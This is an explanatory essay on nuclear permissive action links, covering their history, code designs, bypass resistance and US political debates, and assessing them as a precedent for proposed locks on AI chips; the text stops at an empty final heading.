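# Whom nuclear weapon locks bind, and what that means for locks on AI chips

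## What is a permissive action link, and why is it cited as a model for AI chips?

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon. Without the right code, nobody can arm the weapon or, on some systems, launch it. American weapons laboratories built the first PALs around 1960, and President Kennedy ordered them installed in US nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962. Over the following decades they spread through most of the American arsenal. Writers on AI governance cite the PAL as a precedent for proposed locks in AI chips. A chip with such a lock would not work, or would work slowly, unless an outside party had given permission.

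PALs appeal as a model for AI chips because they restrict the use of a weapon that is already in somebody's hands, and a government has much the same problem with chips it has allowed to go abroad. But a lock always binds some people on behalf of others, and whether the precedent helps depends a good deal on whom PALs bound.

### The code, the order and the guard

The US Department of Energy's *S&S Policy Information Resource*, a glossary of security terms, defines the PAL as a device in or attached to a nuclear weapon system that prevents arming or launching "until the insertion of a prescribed discrete code or combination". The device may include cables and equipment outside the weapon. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a manual on weapon safety, describes a weaker effect. The lock serves to "delay deliberate unauthorized human acts" while making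 authorised use easier. "Delay" is accurate because the lock is one of several barriers. Some weapons also have a tamper response, which disables the weapon when someone tries to get round the code.

One example is an American nuclear bomb at an air base in Germany, which a German pilot would carry in a German aircraft in wartime. The United States is the owning state. It is also the code-holder, the party that issues the code that opens the lock and keeps it secret. Germany is the host government, which has the bomb on its soil but doesn't have the code. The American soldiers who guard the bomb are subordinates of the code-holder, as the crew of an American bomber would be. The possessor is whoever physically has the bomb, with or without the code. Today that is the American guard unit. After a handover it would be the German squadron, and after a theft it would be the thief.

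A newcomer can easily confuse the code that opens the lock, the order that authorises use, and the guarding of the bomb.

The order to use a nuclear weapon comes from the President. The Department of Energy's draft order *Security and Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (1997) defines deliberate unauthorised use as any detonation, launch, release or transfer for use that the President has not authorised and that results from a deliberate attempt to circumvent the command system. The definition does not depend on whether the person knew the code, so someone who entered the correct code without a presidential order would still be using the weapon without authority. A weapon can also be unlocked before its use is authorised. When American B-1 bombers stood on nuclear alert, the PALs in their weapons were already open at take-off, but the crew still had to wait for a separate authorising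 code before using them.

Custody, the physical guarding of the weapon, has its own rules. Under the procedure the Department of Defense described in 1996, orders must reach the German base through two channels. NATO commanders authorize the allied squadron to fly the mission, and American commanders authorize the American guards to transfer and release the bomb. The authority to transfer and the authority to release normally arrive together. The guards hand over the bomb once a valid order has come through both channels. The American unit keeps custody until release and remains accountable for the bomb afterwards. Accountability is a matter of records, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Glossary of Nuclear Weapons Materiel and Related Terms* notes that an accountable officer does not necessarily have the item in his possession. The same glossary distinguishes allocation from release.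 A commander can be allocated a certain number of weapons for war planning without having authority to use any of them.

So a squadron that seized the bomb early would have possession without an order or a code. If a President's order arrived but the code did not, the squadron could not carry out the order, and the American government treats that as a failure too. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), the order currently in force, says "use control" is meant both to ensure timely authorised use and to preclude or delay unauthorised detonation. It lists "denial of authorized use" among the dangers that the department's staff must guard against, which would include a PAL that jammed shut in a war.

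PALs are one kind of use control. The Department of Defense also lists coded systems installed in the bomber or submarine instead of the warhead, and another that blocks the launch of intercontinental missiles until someone enters a code. People who write about the subject regularly confuse PALs with these other systems. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, complained of this confusion in the famous story that the launch code for American missiles was once a row of zeros. Bellovin, a computer scientist who had collected the public information on PALs, added that he was not a professional in the weapons field.

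### What a lock on a chip would be for

AI chips here means the high-end processors that companies install in data centres to train and run AI models. Training a leading model takes thousands of them working together. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard case for governing AI through its hardware. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but chips are physical objects, so a government can detect large clusters of them, count them and keep them from particular buyers. Several key steps in making chips also depend on only a few firms. Governments worried about dangerous AI systems or a rival's military strength therefore try to control chips, so far mainly through export controls, which are legal limits on who may buy them.

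Export controls are crude because they restrict who can buy chips and can't distinguish a weather model from a weapons programme. Inspection may not fix this. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace separating permitted from prohibited computation. These limits have led to interest in hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) that report on, limit or block the chip's use.

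Some of these mechanisms are barely locks. Location verification checks roughly where a chip is, usually from how fast it responds to a trusted server. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) presents it as a cheap way for owners to show that they still have their chips and are complying with export controls. Tamper evidence is a design that leaves lasting signs of interference for an inspector to find, but it doesn't prevent anything. Other proposals are much closer to a PAL. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) observes that chips, unlike raw uranium, are designed products, so engineers can make them lock themselves when someone tampers with them or require periodic authorisation. The most ambitious version, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), puts the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can enforce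 rules, partly so that states can make each other credible promises about what their chips are doing.

These proposals restrain different people. Location verification might catch a smuggler, and the chip's owner may welcome it. A rule-enforcing enclosure might bind a government that had signed a treaty. The word "lock" covers both, which is one reason to be careful with the nuclear comparison.

### Where the comparison enters

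Sastry and colleagues, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a range of universities and institutes, mention the PAL when discussing "multiparty control". Under this arrangement, several independent key-holders must approve before a device will act or change its rules. They describe a chip that would start processing a workload only after every party had signed it cryptographically. Within one country, the signatories might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body, and each could refuse to sign a training run it thought too risky. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes up the idea and compares it to distributing a veto.

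The paper concedes that this may look drastic but cites a precedent in nuclear weapons, which use similar mechanisms called permissive action links (PALs). It says PALs "require multiple authorized individuals" to unlock a weapon, and that involving several parties lowers the risk of error or malice and makes decisions more accountable.

A permissive action link (PAL) needs a code, and one person with the code can open it. None of the official definitions of a PAL mentions a number of people. The requirement for several people comes from the two-person rule, a separate procedure under which no individual may be alone with a nuclear weapon or carry out a critical step alone. In a Minuteman missile control centre, for example, two officers each check a launch order against a sealed code. The sealed codes are kept in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one lock. The officers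 then turn their keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both, and a crew in a second control centre has to do the same. The Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) describes PALs as electro-mechanical "supplements to the administrative controls" on nuclear weapons, and the two-person rule is one of those administrative controls.

The mix-up is common and has some basis. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, also describes PALs as needing two codes and calls this the two-man rule. Some early combination locks let two people each hold half the combination. But splitting a code among staff is an optional way to protect it, and the lock would work without the split.

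A PAL and the two-person rule stop different people. A PAL protects against people who have the weapon but lack the code, however many of them there are. If both officers in a crew decide on their own to fire a weapon, the two-person rule can't stop them, but a PAL still can as long as neither has the code. The two-person rule protects against a lone subordinate and assumes that the others are loyal. If one officer has the code and acts alone, he can unlock the PAL, and only the two-person rule can stop him.

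Neither divides authority, either. The two missile officers check that an order is genuine, but they have no right to judge whether it is wise. An American President can order a nuclear strike without any other official's agreement. The PAL is therefore a weak precedent for the arrangement Sastry and colleagues cite it to support, in which independent bodies each have a veto. A closer nuclear precedent is the dual key, under which two governments must both act before anyone can use a weapon. Canada accepted American warheads for its Bomarc air-defence missiles on those terms in 1963.

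The PAL is a much better match for a different proposal in the same paper, remote enforcement. Under this proposal, the chip carries an operating licence, a signed, expiring permission that a regulator periodically renews. If the licence lapses, the chip stops working or slows down. As with a PAL, someone other than the possessor holds the secret. Sastry and colleagues stress that controls in hardware "travel with" the chip and keep working wherever it goes and whoever owns it.

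They give the nuclear comparison only three sentences and describe all these mechanisms as highly speculative and unproven. They also worry about the politics, because a veto could stop a reckless actor but could equally give enormous power to everyone who holds one. A short analogy can't settle whether a lock would work when the party it restrains owns the device. In the German case, the United States owned the bomb, guarded it and held the code. A company that buys chips owns them outright, and a foreign government may have jurisdiction over the building where they stand.

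### Two conditions for a lock that works

PALs may have worked, so far as they did, for two reasons. The code-holder wanted the lock enough to pay for it, install it and set real codes, and only the code-holder had the codes and the design knowledge needed to bypass the lock. If that is right, the precedent is narrow. It shows that a state can lock its own weapons against its own people and its guests, but it provides little evidence on whether a device can be locked against its owner.

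The U.S. Department of Energy's current order, from 2026, requires that protective features in weapon designs be consistent with the military's operational requirements, and that research staff protect information about new use-control measures. We would expect such rules from a state that wants the lock and means to keep its secrets. But they are weak evidence about why the lock worked, since officials could write the same rules for a lock that had never stopped anyone.

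The first condition requires only that the code-holder want the lock, so resentment among the people it binds doesn't count against the condition. Their resentment becomes a problem if they also manage the codes, since they can then pick one that everybody knows. Strong evidence against the first condition would be a state that had accepted an effective lock on its own arsenal with the key under foreign control. Strong evidence against the second would be a lock that held even though the possessor knew how it was built or had the code. If a lock failed while its secrets stayed safe, that would show that the two conditions together are not enough.

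The locks may also have done very little, and guards, loyalty and alliance politics may have been what prevented unauthorised launches. The absence of such launches can't rule this out, because American submarines carried nuclear missiles for decades without PALs and no crew fired one without authorisation. Better evidence would come from someone who had the weapons, had reason to want control of them, and lacked the codes. There are few such cases, and the closest is Ukraine in the years after the Soviet Union broke up.

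## How does the lock stop someone who has the weapon in hand?

Someone who has the weapon but not permission to use it can try to find the code or bypass the lock. American weapon designers made the code harder to find by lengthening it and limiting the number of wrong guesses. They made the lock harder to bypass by burying it inside the weapon, and later by designing the weapon to disable itself if anyone tampered with it.

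All of this assumes that other protections have already failed. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) defines use control as preventing unauthorised use by someone who has already reached the weapon. S2C stands for safety, security and control. Stevens was an engineer who worked on weapon safety for three decades, much of that time at Sandia, the American laboratory that developed the first coded switches.

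### From combination locks to twelve digits

The earliest locks were mechanical combination locks. Depending on the weapon, they blocked a space where a component had to go, interrupted an electrical circuit or kept people away from the arming controls. The Department of State's list of control systems shows these locks, with five-digit combinations, on nuclear artillery shells, demolition charges and two types of missile. Half of the locks in service in 1981 were still of this kind, according to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004).

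The electrical lock began as a safety device. Many warheads contain an environmental sensor, which keeps the weapon from arming until it has gone through something like a rocket launch or a long fall. A demolition charge never does, because soldiers put it in place and leave. Don Wilkes, an engineer at Sandia, had invented a switch that could replace the sensor. It closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. Stevens says the pulses were a code, though not a cryptographic one. Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory heard about the switch at a routine briefing in 1960. Late that year he toured NATO bases with a congressional committee that was worried about who really controlled the weapons there, and he realized that the switch could keep a weapon locked until somebody supplied the code.

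This first version, which engineers later called category A, went onto missiles. The crew had to plug a portable controller into the weapon and enter the code on the ground, before committing the missile to its target. The hardware weighed about 25 pounds with its controller and batteries, and Sandia's engineers took it on passenger flights to Washington to show officials.

Category B did a similar job for bombs but used fewer wires, so a pilot could enter the code from the cockpit. An aircraft could take off with its bombs locked and get the code by radio in flight. Crews could also check a code, relock a weapon, and change the code (rekeying). Many published accounts leave out Category C, which had a longer code and may have been only a late model of B.

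Category D, which the laboratories designed for the Lance missile, can be armed with any of six codes, according to the State Department's list. Weapons can therefore be divided into groups, so that a single transmitted code unlocks one group and leaves the others locked. Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, a student paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adds that categories D and F accept training codes. A weapon that receives a training code responds as though it had unlocked but stays locked, so crews can practise the whole procedure on real weapons. Other codes disable the weapon. Category F has much the same functions, but its code is twice as long.

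Elliott and *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (Nuclear Weapon Archive, 1997) describe the code lengths and try limits roughly as follows. The published lists skip from D to F.

| Lock | Code | Wrong tries |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination | Usually three to five digits | No limit |
| Category A | Four digits | No limit |
| Category B | Four digits | Limit in later versions |
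| Category C | Six digits | Limited |
| Category D | Six digits, several codes | Limited |
| Category F | Twelve digits, several codes | Limited |

The category A switch had only a tenth as many possible combinations as the five-digit mechanical locks it was supposed to improve on. The early gains came instead from making the switch harder to reach and, with category B, from letting a crew operate it from a distance and change the code easily.

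### How hard is it to guess the code?

Suppose a thief has a weapon with a four-digit code and no limit on tries, and can enter one code every ten seconds. Trying all 10,000 codes would take 100,000 seconds, or just under 28 hours, and on average he'd need half that. A six-digit code would take him up to 116 days at the same speed, which is a long time for a thief, though perhaps not for a government.

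If the lock allows only ten tries at a six-digit code (also an assumption, since the real limits aren't public), the thief can test ten of the million possible codes. His chance of success is 1 in 100,000, however fast he works. With the same limit, even a four-digit code would leave him a chance of only 1 in 1,000, so a limit protects better than two extra digits against a thief who has plenty of time.

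Group codes weaken this protection slightly. If any of six different codes will open a category D weapon, the thief's chance with ten tries rises to about 6 in 100,000. If he has a hundred weapons that share a single code, he can make ten tries on each, which raises his chance to 1 in 1,000. A twelve-digit code nearly eliminates both problems, because ten tries at a single code have a 1 in 100 billion chance of success.

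But a limit on wrong tries can also block authorized use. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, too many wrong tries cause a lockout, which on later category B locks lasts until someone resets the weapon. Bellovin writes that with recent locks, the weapon disables itself permanently. In either case, a frightened crew that mistypes the code too often could lose a weapon the President has ordered it to use, and a saboteur could enter wrong codes on purpose.

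The arithmetic also depends on guessing being the only way to find the code, which wasn't true of the first electromechanical switch. Sandia sent prototypes to a facility of the National Security Agency, the American code-breaking organisation, which tried for about two weeks to pick the code and failed. John Kane, who worked in the same Sandia division as the switch's inventor, wasn't satisfied, so he ran his own experiments and found a way to pick it.

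Kane's success led Sandia to assign engineers to attack its own locks. It called them "blackhatters" to distinguish them from the "whitehat" designers. From July 1963 to November 1965 it also paid outside contractors, including the Stanford Research Institute, to look for weaknesses. Kane had worked in the same division as the designer, and Stevens concluded from his success that close knowledge of small electromechanical switches may matter more in an attacker than independence from the design. Wilkes himself later joined the attackers and worked on ways to defeat more advanced systems.

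### Going round the lock

This kind of lock leaves a gap in a circuit that the weapon needs in order to arm, and entering the code closes the gap. But anyone who can reach the wires on both sides of the gap may be able to connect them without the code, however long it is. The first PALs were vulnerable to this because engineers had attached them to the weapon's existing wiring. Bellovin says bypassing them was difficult but possible. Some had false markings to mislead anyone without the manual.

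Designers therefore moved the lock deep inside the weapon, where an intruder would have to take a good deal apart to reach it. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing a PAL to taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. Bellovin also drew from PALs a general rule for placing a lock, which is to find the one path every authorised use has to take and block it, since a lock on one of several possible paths doesn't achieve much.

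Burying the lock only delays an intruder, and a patient one with good tools might eventually get past it. For that reason, President Kennedy also used his 1962 order on PALs to tell the weapons laboratories to work on mechanisms that would make a weapon destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. The Livermore laboratory started the work, and Sandia took it over in 1963. Stevens remembers it as a strange engineering problem because weapon engineers normally had a performance specification to design and test against, but nobody had defined what kind of attacker the weapon would face or how it should respond.

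The laboratory had solved the problem well enough by 1965 and finished its development projects. It then disbanded the design team and shelved the technology because it had no customer yet. Having the technology was evidently not enough to get it installed. For years many weapons in the field had much simpler protection, though those with category D and F locks eventually got tamper responses.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official handbook, describes two ways of disabling a weapon. A person must trigger a command disablement system, which then breaks essential components without violence. An active protection system senses an attempt to reach the critical components and automatically damages or destroys them. Command disablement is useful to a guard who can see that he is about to lose the weapon, but active protection still works after the guard has gone,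 so it is the feature that matters against someone who has the weapon. The handbook says that not every weapon has either system.

Before these systems existed, a 1961 manual told guards facing capture to set off explosive charges fastened to the outside of the weapons or, as a last resort, to burn the weapons with fuel. Stevens watched troops rehearse this at sites across Europe. He admired their speed, but afterwards worried about the damage around the site if they ever did it for real.

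### Why the safety devices are not locks

Nuclear weapons also contain safety devices that guard against accidents such as fires, crashes and lightning strikes. These are easy to mistake for PALs because they too keep electricity from reaching the detonators, but they are not meant to stop a person from setting off the weapon.

According to the Department of Defense's handbook, a barrier surrounds the components that can set off the explosion and keeps stray electrical energy out. The barrier has gates, called strong links, which open only for a particular pattern of signals. A modern weapon has two strong links. A human has to supply the pattern for the first, to show that somebody intends to use the weapon. The second opens when sensors register the right sequence of movements, such as a missile's climb out of the atmosphere and its return. The barrier also encloses weak links, parts that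 the weapon needs to work and that engineers design to fail early. In a fire hot enough to threaten the barrier, a weak link should fail before a strong link does, which disables the weapon.

Safety standards require that, before the weapon gets its enabling signals, the chance of a premature nuclear explosion be no more than one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in any credible accident. Engineers can estimate such odds for hazards like lightning and fire, but they can't put a similar number on a clever opponent, who can plan ahead.

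A strong link resembles a PAL in some ways. Elliott describes one that requires a sequence of 24 events and locks up at the first wrong one. But Bellovin points out that the correct pattern isn't classified. It has to be one that a burning aircraft would never produce by chance, and it still works if everybody knows it, whereas a PAL's code is useless once the wrong person knows it.

Environmental sensors protect against accidents and make a stolen warhead harder to use without a missile to launch it on. They don't stop someone who has the complete system and uses it as designed, as an allied squadron could.

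Sandia insisted on keeping the safety devices physically separate from the lock, and even had different groups develop them. One reason was that the two should operate at different times. The safety switches should close as late as possible, ideally after the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target, while commanders want the lock open as soon as a proper order arrives so that it can't delay the mission.

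The two aims conflicted in the case of the B61-5, a bomb that stood on alert on F-4 aircraft in Europe. The F-4 was too old to carry the equipment that would send the strong link its signal in flight. Stevens argued that the loading crew should send the signal on the ground, when they entered the PAL code. The Air Force preferred to bypass the strong link, so the bombs stood on alert in peacetime without one of their two protections against accidental detonation. The PAL, a separate device, did not depend on the strong link.

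### How strong is the lock?

In *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*, a history of the PAL, Peter Stein and Feaver (1987) reported a belief that nobody could detonate a category D or F weapon without the code, even if they had the weapon, a set of drawings and the technical skill of an American national laboratory.

If that is right, the best PALs depended less on secret designs than is assumed in the argument about why they worked. Even if the design leaked, the lock would still hold as long as the code stayed secret.

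Stein and Feaver's claim covers only the two most advanced categories. They also say that a weapon that has disabled itself must go back to the weapons plant for reassembly, so the damage is permanent unless whoever has the weapon also has a weapons plant. And because their claim is only about setting off the weapon as it stands, it doesn't rule out a state taking the weapon apart and using the material to build another.

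Official descriptions are more cautious. The record of Admiral Gerald Miller's testimony to a House subcommittee in March 1976 describes PALs as developed to "reduce the probability of an unauthorized nuclear detonation". The Department of Defense's 1996 manual, published nine years after Stein and Feaver's book, still describes measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. The officials were probably more cautious partly because they had to cover the whole range of locks, including mechanical ones, and because someone writing a safety manual has no reason to boast. Still, neither official text supports the claim that the best locks are unbeatable.

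Nobody outside the American weapons programme can test either version. Bellovin searched libraries and filed freedom-of-information requests, but said he still knew nothing definite about how PALs work. His view that the category F lock can't be bypassed is a judgement from published hints. The laboratories' own tests are better evidence, but the first switch is a reason to be careful with them. If Sandia had stopped after the National Security Agency's two weeks, the switch would be on record as a lock that expert code-breakers had failed to pick. Passing such tests means only that nobody who was allowed to try has beaten the lock yet.

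So Stein and Feaver's claim is plausible and reflects what informed people believed, but it doesn't demonstrate that a device can stop an owner who knows how it was built.

### Codes, drawings and guards

Sandia's attack exercises tested the hardware but not the handling of codes. Even the strongest lock is useless once the possessor has the code. Elliott explains that if one headquarters keeps all the codes, an enemy can make the whole arsenal useless by destroying that headquarters or cutting its communications. But each further level of command that gets the codes is another place from which they can leak.

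Bellovin describes the American compromise as distributing the codes fairly widely but in encrypted form, so that air bases held codes they couldn't read. He suggests that the message authorising use could carry the decryption key, though he doesn't claim to know that it did. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the custodians also usually changed the codes on a regular schedule. This makes an old leak harmless as long as the code-holder can still reach the weapon to change its code, but it wouldn't stop a thief who had taken the weapon and already knew the current code.

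The early locks depended most on keeping their design secret, because a false label fools only people who haven't read the manual and a switch near the surface is safe only from people who don't know where it is. Later designers tried to rely less on secrecy. Bellovin interprets the safety literature to mean that the vital secret should not be inside the device at all, because an attacker who has the device can take it apart and look. The government has still kept the details of even its best locks classified. That may simply be prudent, but it means there has been no public test of whether those locks would hold up without the secrecy.

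The Department of Defense's handbook measures an intruder's progress towards a weapon by how long each step takes him. Barriers slow him down to give guards time to arrive, and if he gets the weapon anyway, the guards have orders to recover it immediately by whatever means are necessary. The department stages mock attacks to test whether this works. Even a weak lock may be good enough if the guards return before the intruder can break it. For example, a category A code that would take 28 hours to break is adequate if the guards will return within an hour.

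Elliott thinks the early locks rested on that kind of assumption. Loyal colleagues would stop a rogue officer from sitting beside a missile and trying all 10,000 codes, but a thief who had moved the weapon to a quiet building could try them all. A government that controls the land where the weapon stands may have years, as Ukraine's did in the 1990s, because it doesn't face the deadline that American guards would impose.

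## Who in the United States wanted the locks, and who resisted them?

The weapons laboratories, the Kennedy White House and some members of Congress wanted the locks, but the armed forces mostly didn't. The supporters also disagreed about which weapons to lock. The congressmen who first asked for locks wanted them on weapons that allied forces would use, but Kennedy decided to lock American forces' weapons as well.

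The congressmen belonged to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme for both houses. When Congress loosened the law on nuclear cooperation with allies in 1958, officials promised the committee that American forces would keep custody of the weapons, and the committee repeated the promise to the rest of Congress. Ramey, the committee's executive director, complained in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the Defense Department then agreed to put American warheads on allied Thor and Jupiter missiles under a "two key" system, and officially told the committee only when it asked. Under this system, an American and an allied officer each held a key. Ramey's job made him hardly neutral, but his complaint helps explain why the committee's members wanted to see the bases for themselves.

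### What the committee found in Europe

They went in November and December 1960. Some allied fighter-bombers were standing on alert with American bombs attached, ready to take off within five minutes. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* records a February 1961 briefing at which Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, described how the Americans guarded two of these aircraft. One American officer sat near a telephone in the pilots' ready room, one American serviceman stood inside the fence with the aircraft, and four guards stood outside it. Wiesner said that anyone who wanted to could have taken off with the bombs, and that the arrangement broke American law. Marvin Stern, a Pentagon official at the same briefing, said a congressman had found the American key to a two-key system hanging on a control-room wall.

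Harold Agnew, the Los Alamos scientist who travelled with the committee, asked a young American sentry at a German base what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot. Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead, which Gizmodo quotes as "shoot at those things and don't worry about it". The story rests on Agnew's memory years later. His advice made sense because another pilot could replace a dead one, but relying on a sentry's rifle was still a poor way to control a nuclear weapon.

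Chet Holifield, who chaired the committee, explained its fears to General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at a closed session in September 1962. He called American control of the weapons "just a token custody" (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). He worried about espionage and sabotage in countries with unstable governments or many communists, and about a "Colonel's Revolt", in which allied officers would seize the weapons. He had recently read that machine-gun bullets had gone through President de Gaulle's car, and he didn't know who might govern France after de Gaulle. These fears were all about allies, and nothing Holifield said about the 1960 trip suggests that he had come home worried about American officers.

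### Agnew's memo and the Joint Chiefs' answer

Agnew already knew of a coded switch at Sandia that could keep a weapon locked. On 5 January 1961, a few weeks after the trip, the heads of Los Alamos and Sandia sent his proposal to the general who handled military applications at the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons.

The proposal was to put a small receiver with a resettable code in a hard-to-reach part of the weapon and wire it to a socket on the outside. Agnew's appendix listed which circuits to interrupt in each type of weapon. Interrupting the arming circuits was more practical than cutting the wires to the detonators. One older bomb had 92 detonators, so a lock on the wires would have needed 92 switches. A bomb with a lock only on its detonators could also still arm itself without the code, which would have made it more dangerous to handle.

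The Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the Marines all opposed locks. So did General Power, who headed Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American bomber and missile force, and General Norstad, NATO's supreme commander. The Joint Chiefs argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness". They cared more about readiness and thought the weapons in Europe were safe enough, given what the troops had to be able to do with them.

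Peter Feaver, who co-wrote the 1987 PAL history, later called the underlying difficulty the always/never problem. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), his book on civilian control of American nuclear weapons, he explains that leaders want the weapons always to work when they order their use, and never to work otherwise. Most measures that help with "never" make "always" harder to achieve. A lock, for example, adds one more thing that has to go right before a weapon works.

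The Joint Chiefs had good reason to worry about "always". Lemnitzer told the committee that communications in a nuclear war would be tenuous, so the loss of a headquarters could leave American troops with weapons they couldn't unlock. "We can be disarmed in effect", he said, by a device the government had hurried through. The committee had itself found evidence of weak communications on its trip, at a base that depended on commercial telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris.

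Some officers also unofficially counted on aircraft commanders to attack without orders if headquarters was destroyed, and locks would have prevented that. Stern, who had studied the control of American strategic forces for six months, found that an enemy could eliminate the top commanders with only a few weapons, and that this didn't much trouble the military. They assumed that aircraft commanders, as loyal Americans, would know a war had begun and would attack. Stern objected that uncoordinated commanders would miss many of their targets, and that one of them might start a war by mistake. Lincoln Air Force Base was only 40 miles from SAC's headquarters in Omaha, so a pilot there who saw a mushroom cloud from an accident might conclude that the Soviet Union had attacked. A coded lock would stop that pilot, but it would also stop all the others if the attack was real and nobody was left to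 send the code.

Civilian officials were more sympathetic to locks. In July 1961 a legal adviser's office at the State Department reviewed two defence papers. The State Department's *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961) supports the paper proposing an "interlock" and criticises the Joint Chiefs' paper on readiness and safety. A task force under General Earle Partridge took a middle position that year. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II*, a reprint of notes by the National Security Archive, reports that Partridge thought the safeguards on weapons under American control were adequate, but wanted more protection against the seizure of weapons assigned to allied forces. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, told Kennedy that the task force hadn't really focused on the security of the weapons.

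### Wiesner's four objectives

In May 1962 Wiesner sent Kennedy a memorandum on what locks could do and what they would cost. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains both this memorandum and Kennedy's decision. Wiesner set out four possible objectives, in order of technical difficulty:

1. Stop a single psychotic individual from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
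3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during high tension or actual combat.
4. Make sure that nobody could use a weapon after an organised group or a foreign power had seized it by force.

Wiesner thought that existing measures already gave some protection against a psychotic, and that available locks could not fully protect a seized weapon, because that would require a tamper response. The equipment was mainly useful between those two cases. He believed that it would give further and "probably decisive" protection against a disturbed individual, and would "certainly deter" unauthorised use by the forces holding the weapons. "Deter" is weaker than "prevent", and Wiesner admitted that the equipment left something to be desired.

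So the crash programme proposed by Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, wasn't designed to defeat a government that had taken a weapon and had time to work on it. Wiesner told Kennedy that protection against a hostile state was the one objective the equipment couldn't fully meet. The best locks added that protection later, so Kennedy's decision is a weak precedent for locking a device against a hostile state.

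Wiesner didn't recommend an objective. He offered Kennedy five programmes, each broader than the last.

| Weapons to lock | Estimated completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| All weapons for allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | About $8 million |
| All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | About $10 million |
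| The same, plus American forces' weapons in NATO commands, except those on American systems in Britain | March 1964 | About $15 million |
| The same, plus American weapons in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters | August 1964 | About $23 million |

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the broadest programme. His order, National Security Action Memorandum 160, committed the government to buy locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, "for both non-U.S. and U.S. forces". By Wiesner's estimates, locking every weapon meant for allies would have cost about $10 million, so more than half of the money Kennedy committed was for locks on weapons for American forces.

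### Why did Kennedy's order cover Americans?

One reason is that risks on Wiesner's list also applied to Americans. A psychotic could be an American, and American troops under attack might fire without orders. But the White House was also thinking about the alliance. The notes that OpEdNews reprints suggest that officials may have rejected the cheapest programme because it seemed unfair to the allies, though the wording there is only "perhaps".

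Holifield's complaints to Lemnitzer support this explanation. He said some of the President's advisers were too concerned with treating every NATO country alike. For example, he said the government had recently decided not to give two-stage weapons, a more powerful type, to allied alert forces, and had then taken them away from American alert units too for the sake of uniformity. If officials reasoned the same way about locks, American units in Europe got them partly so that the allies wouldn't feel singled out.

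Three months after Kennedy's order, the committee that had started the campaign for locks was unhappy with the result. Holifield told Lemnitzer, the country's most senior officer, that the government had gone "a little bit further than we had anticipated". He wanted locks used selectively, against saboteurs and spies, and saw no need for them on American ships or on other weapons "completely in our own hands". Lemnitzer agreed, accepting that locks were useful in certain areas but questioning any move to put them on weapons in purely American custody.

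Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the code, including the American officer who guarded the weapon in the field. If circumstances demanded it, the government could give that officer the code and "revert to the state of readiness and control that exists today". This made the programme easier for the military to accept, because installing the locks didn't settle who would have the code. It also meant that the government could install every lock Kennedy had ordered without changing who actually controlled the weapons.

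At the February 1961 briefing, Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, suggested giving host countries their own "go" code, so that two governments would have to authorise the use of a weapon. Officials said it was feasible to build a system that required signals from NATO's commander, the United States and the host country. Wiesner's memorandum didn't include such a system among its five programmes, all of which assumed that Americans would hold the code.

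### Why the military came round

The services eventually accepted locks because locks let them spread their weapons out. If an army keeps its nuclear weapons in a few storage sites, guards can watch them closely, but an enemy can destroy or capture many of them in one attack. Moving them to units in the field makes them harder to destroy, but it leaves each weapon with fewer guards and puts it closer to the front line and, in Europe, to allied troops. A lock makes this less risky because a commander can send out the weapon and withhold the code.

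Kennedy had also given the services a reason to cooperate. According to the National Security Archive, he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted the dispersal of weapons to NATO allies until plans for locks were under way. Even commanders who disliked the locks had to accept them to get more weapons in Europe.

Dispersal also weakens the Joint Chiefs' argument that no device can increase both safety and readiness. They were right about a single weapon in a fixed place, since a lock can only make that weapon harder to use. But a force with locks can move its weapons to places where they're more likely to survive an attack, which would leave more of them to use. Whether readiness rises overall depends on whether the codes can reach the weapons, so Lemnitzer was still right to worry about communications.

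The services accepted the locks grudgingly, because they wanted the weapons dispersed and locks were the condition. Their acceptance doesn't show that they had changed their minds about the danger.

### A slow rollout

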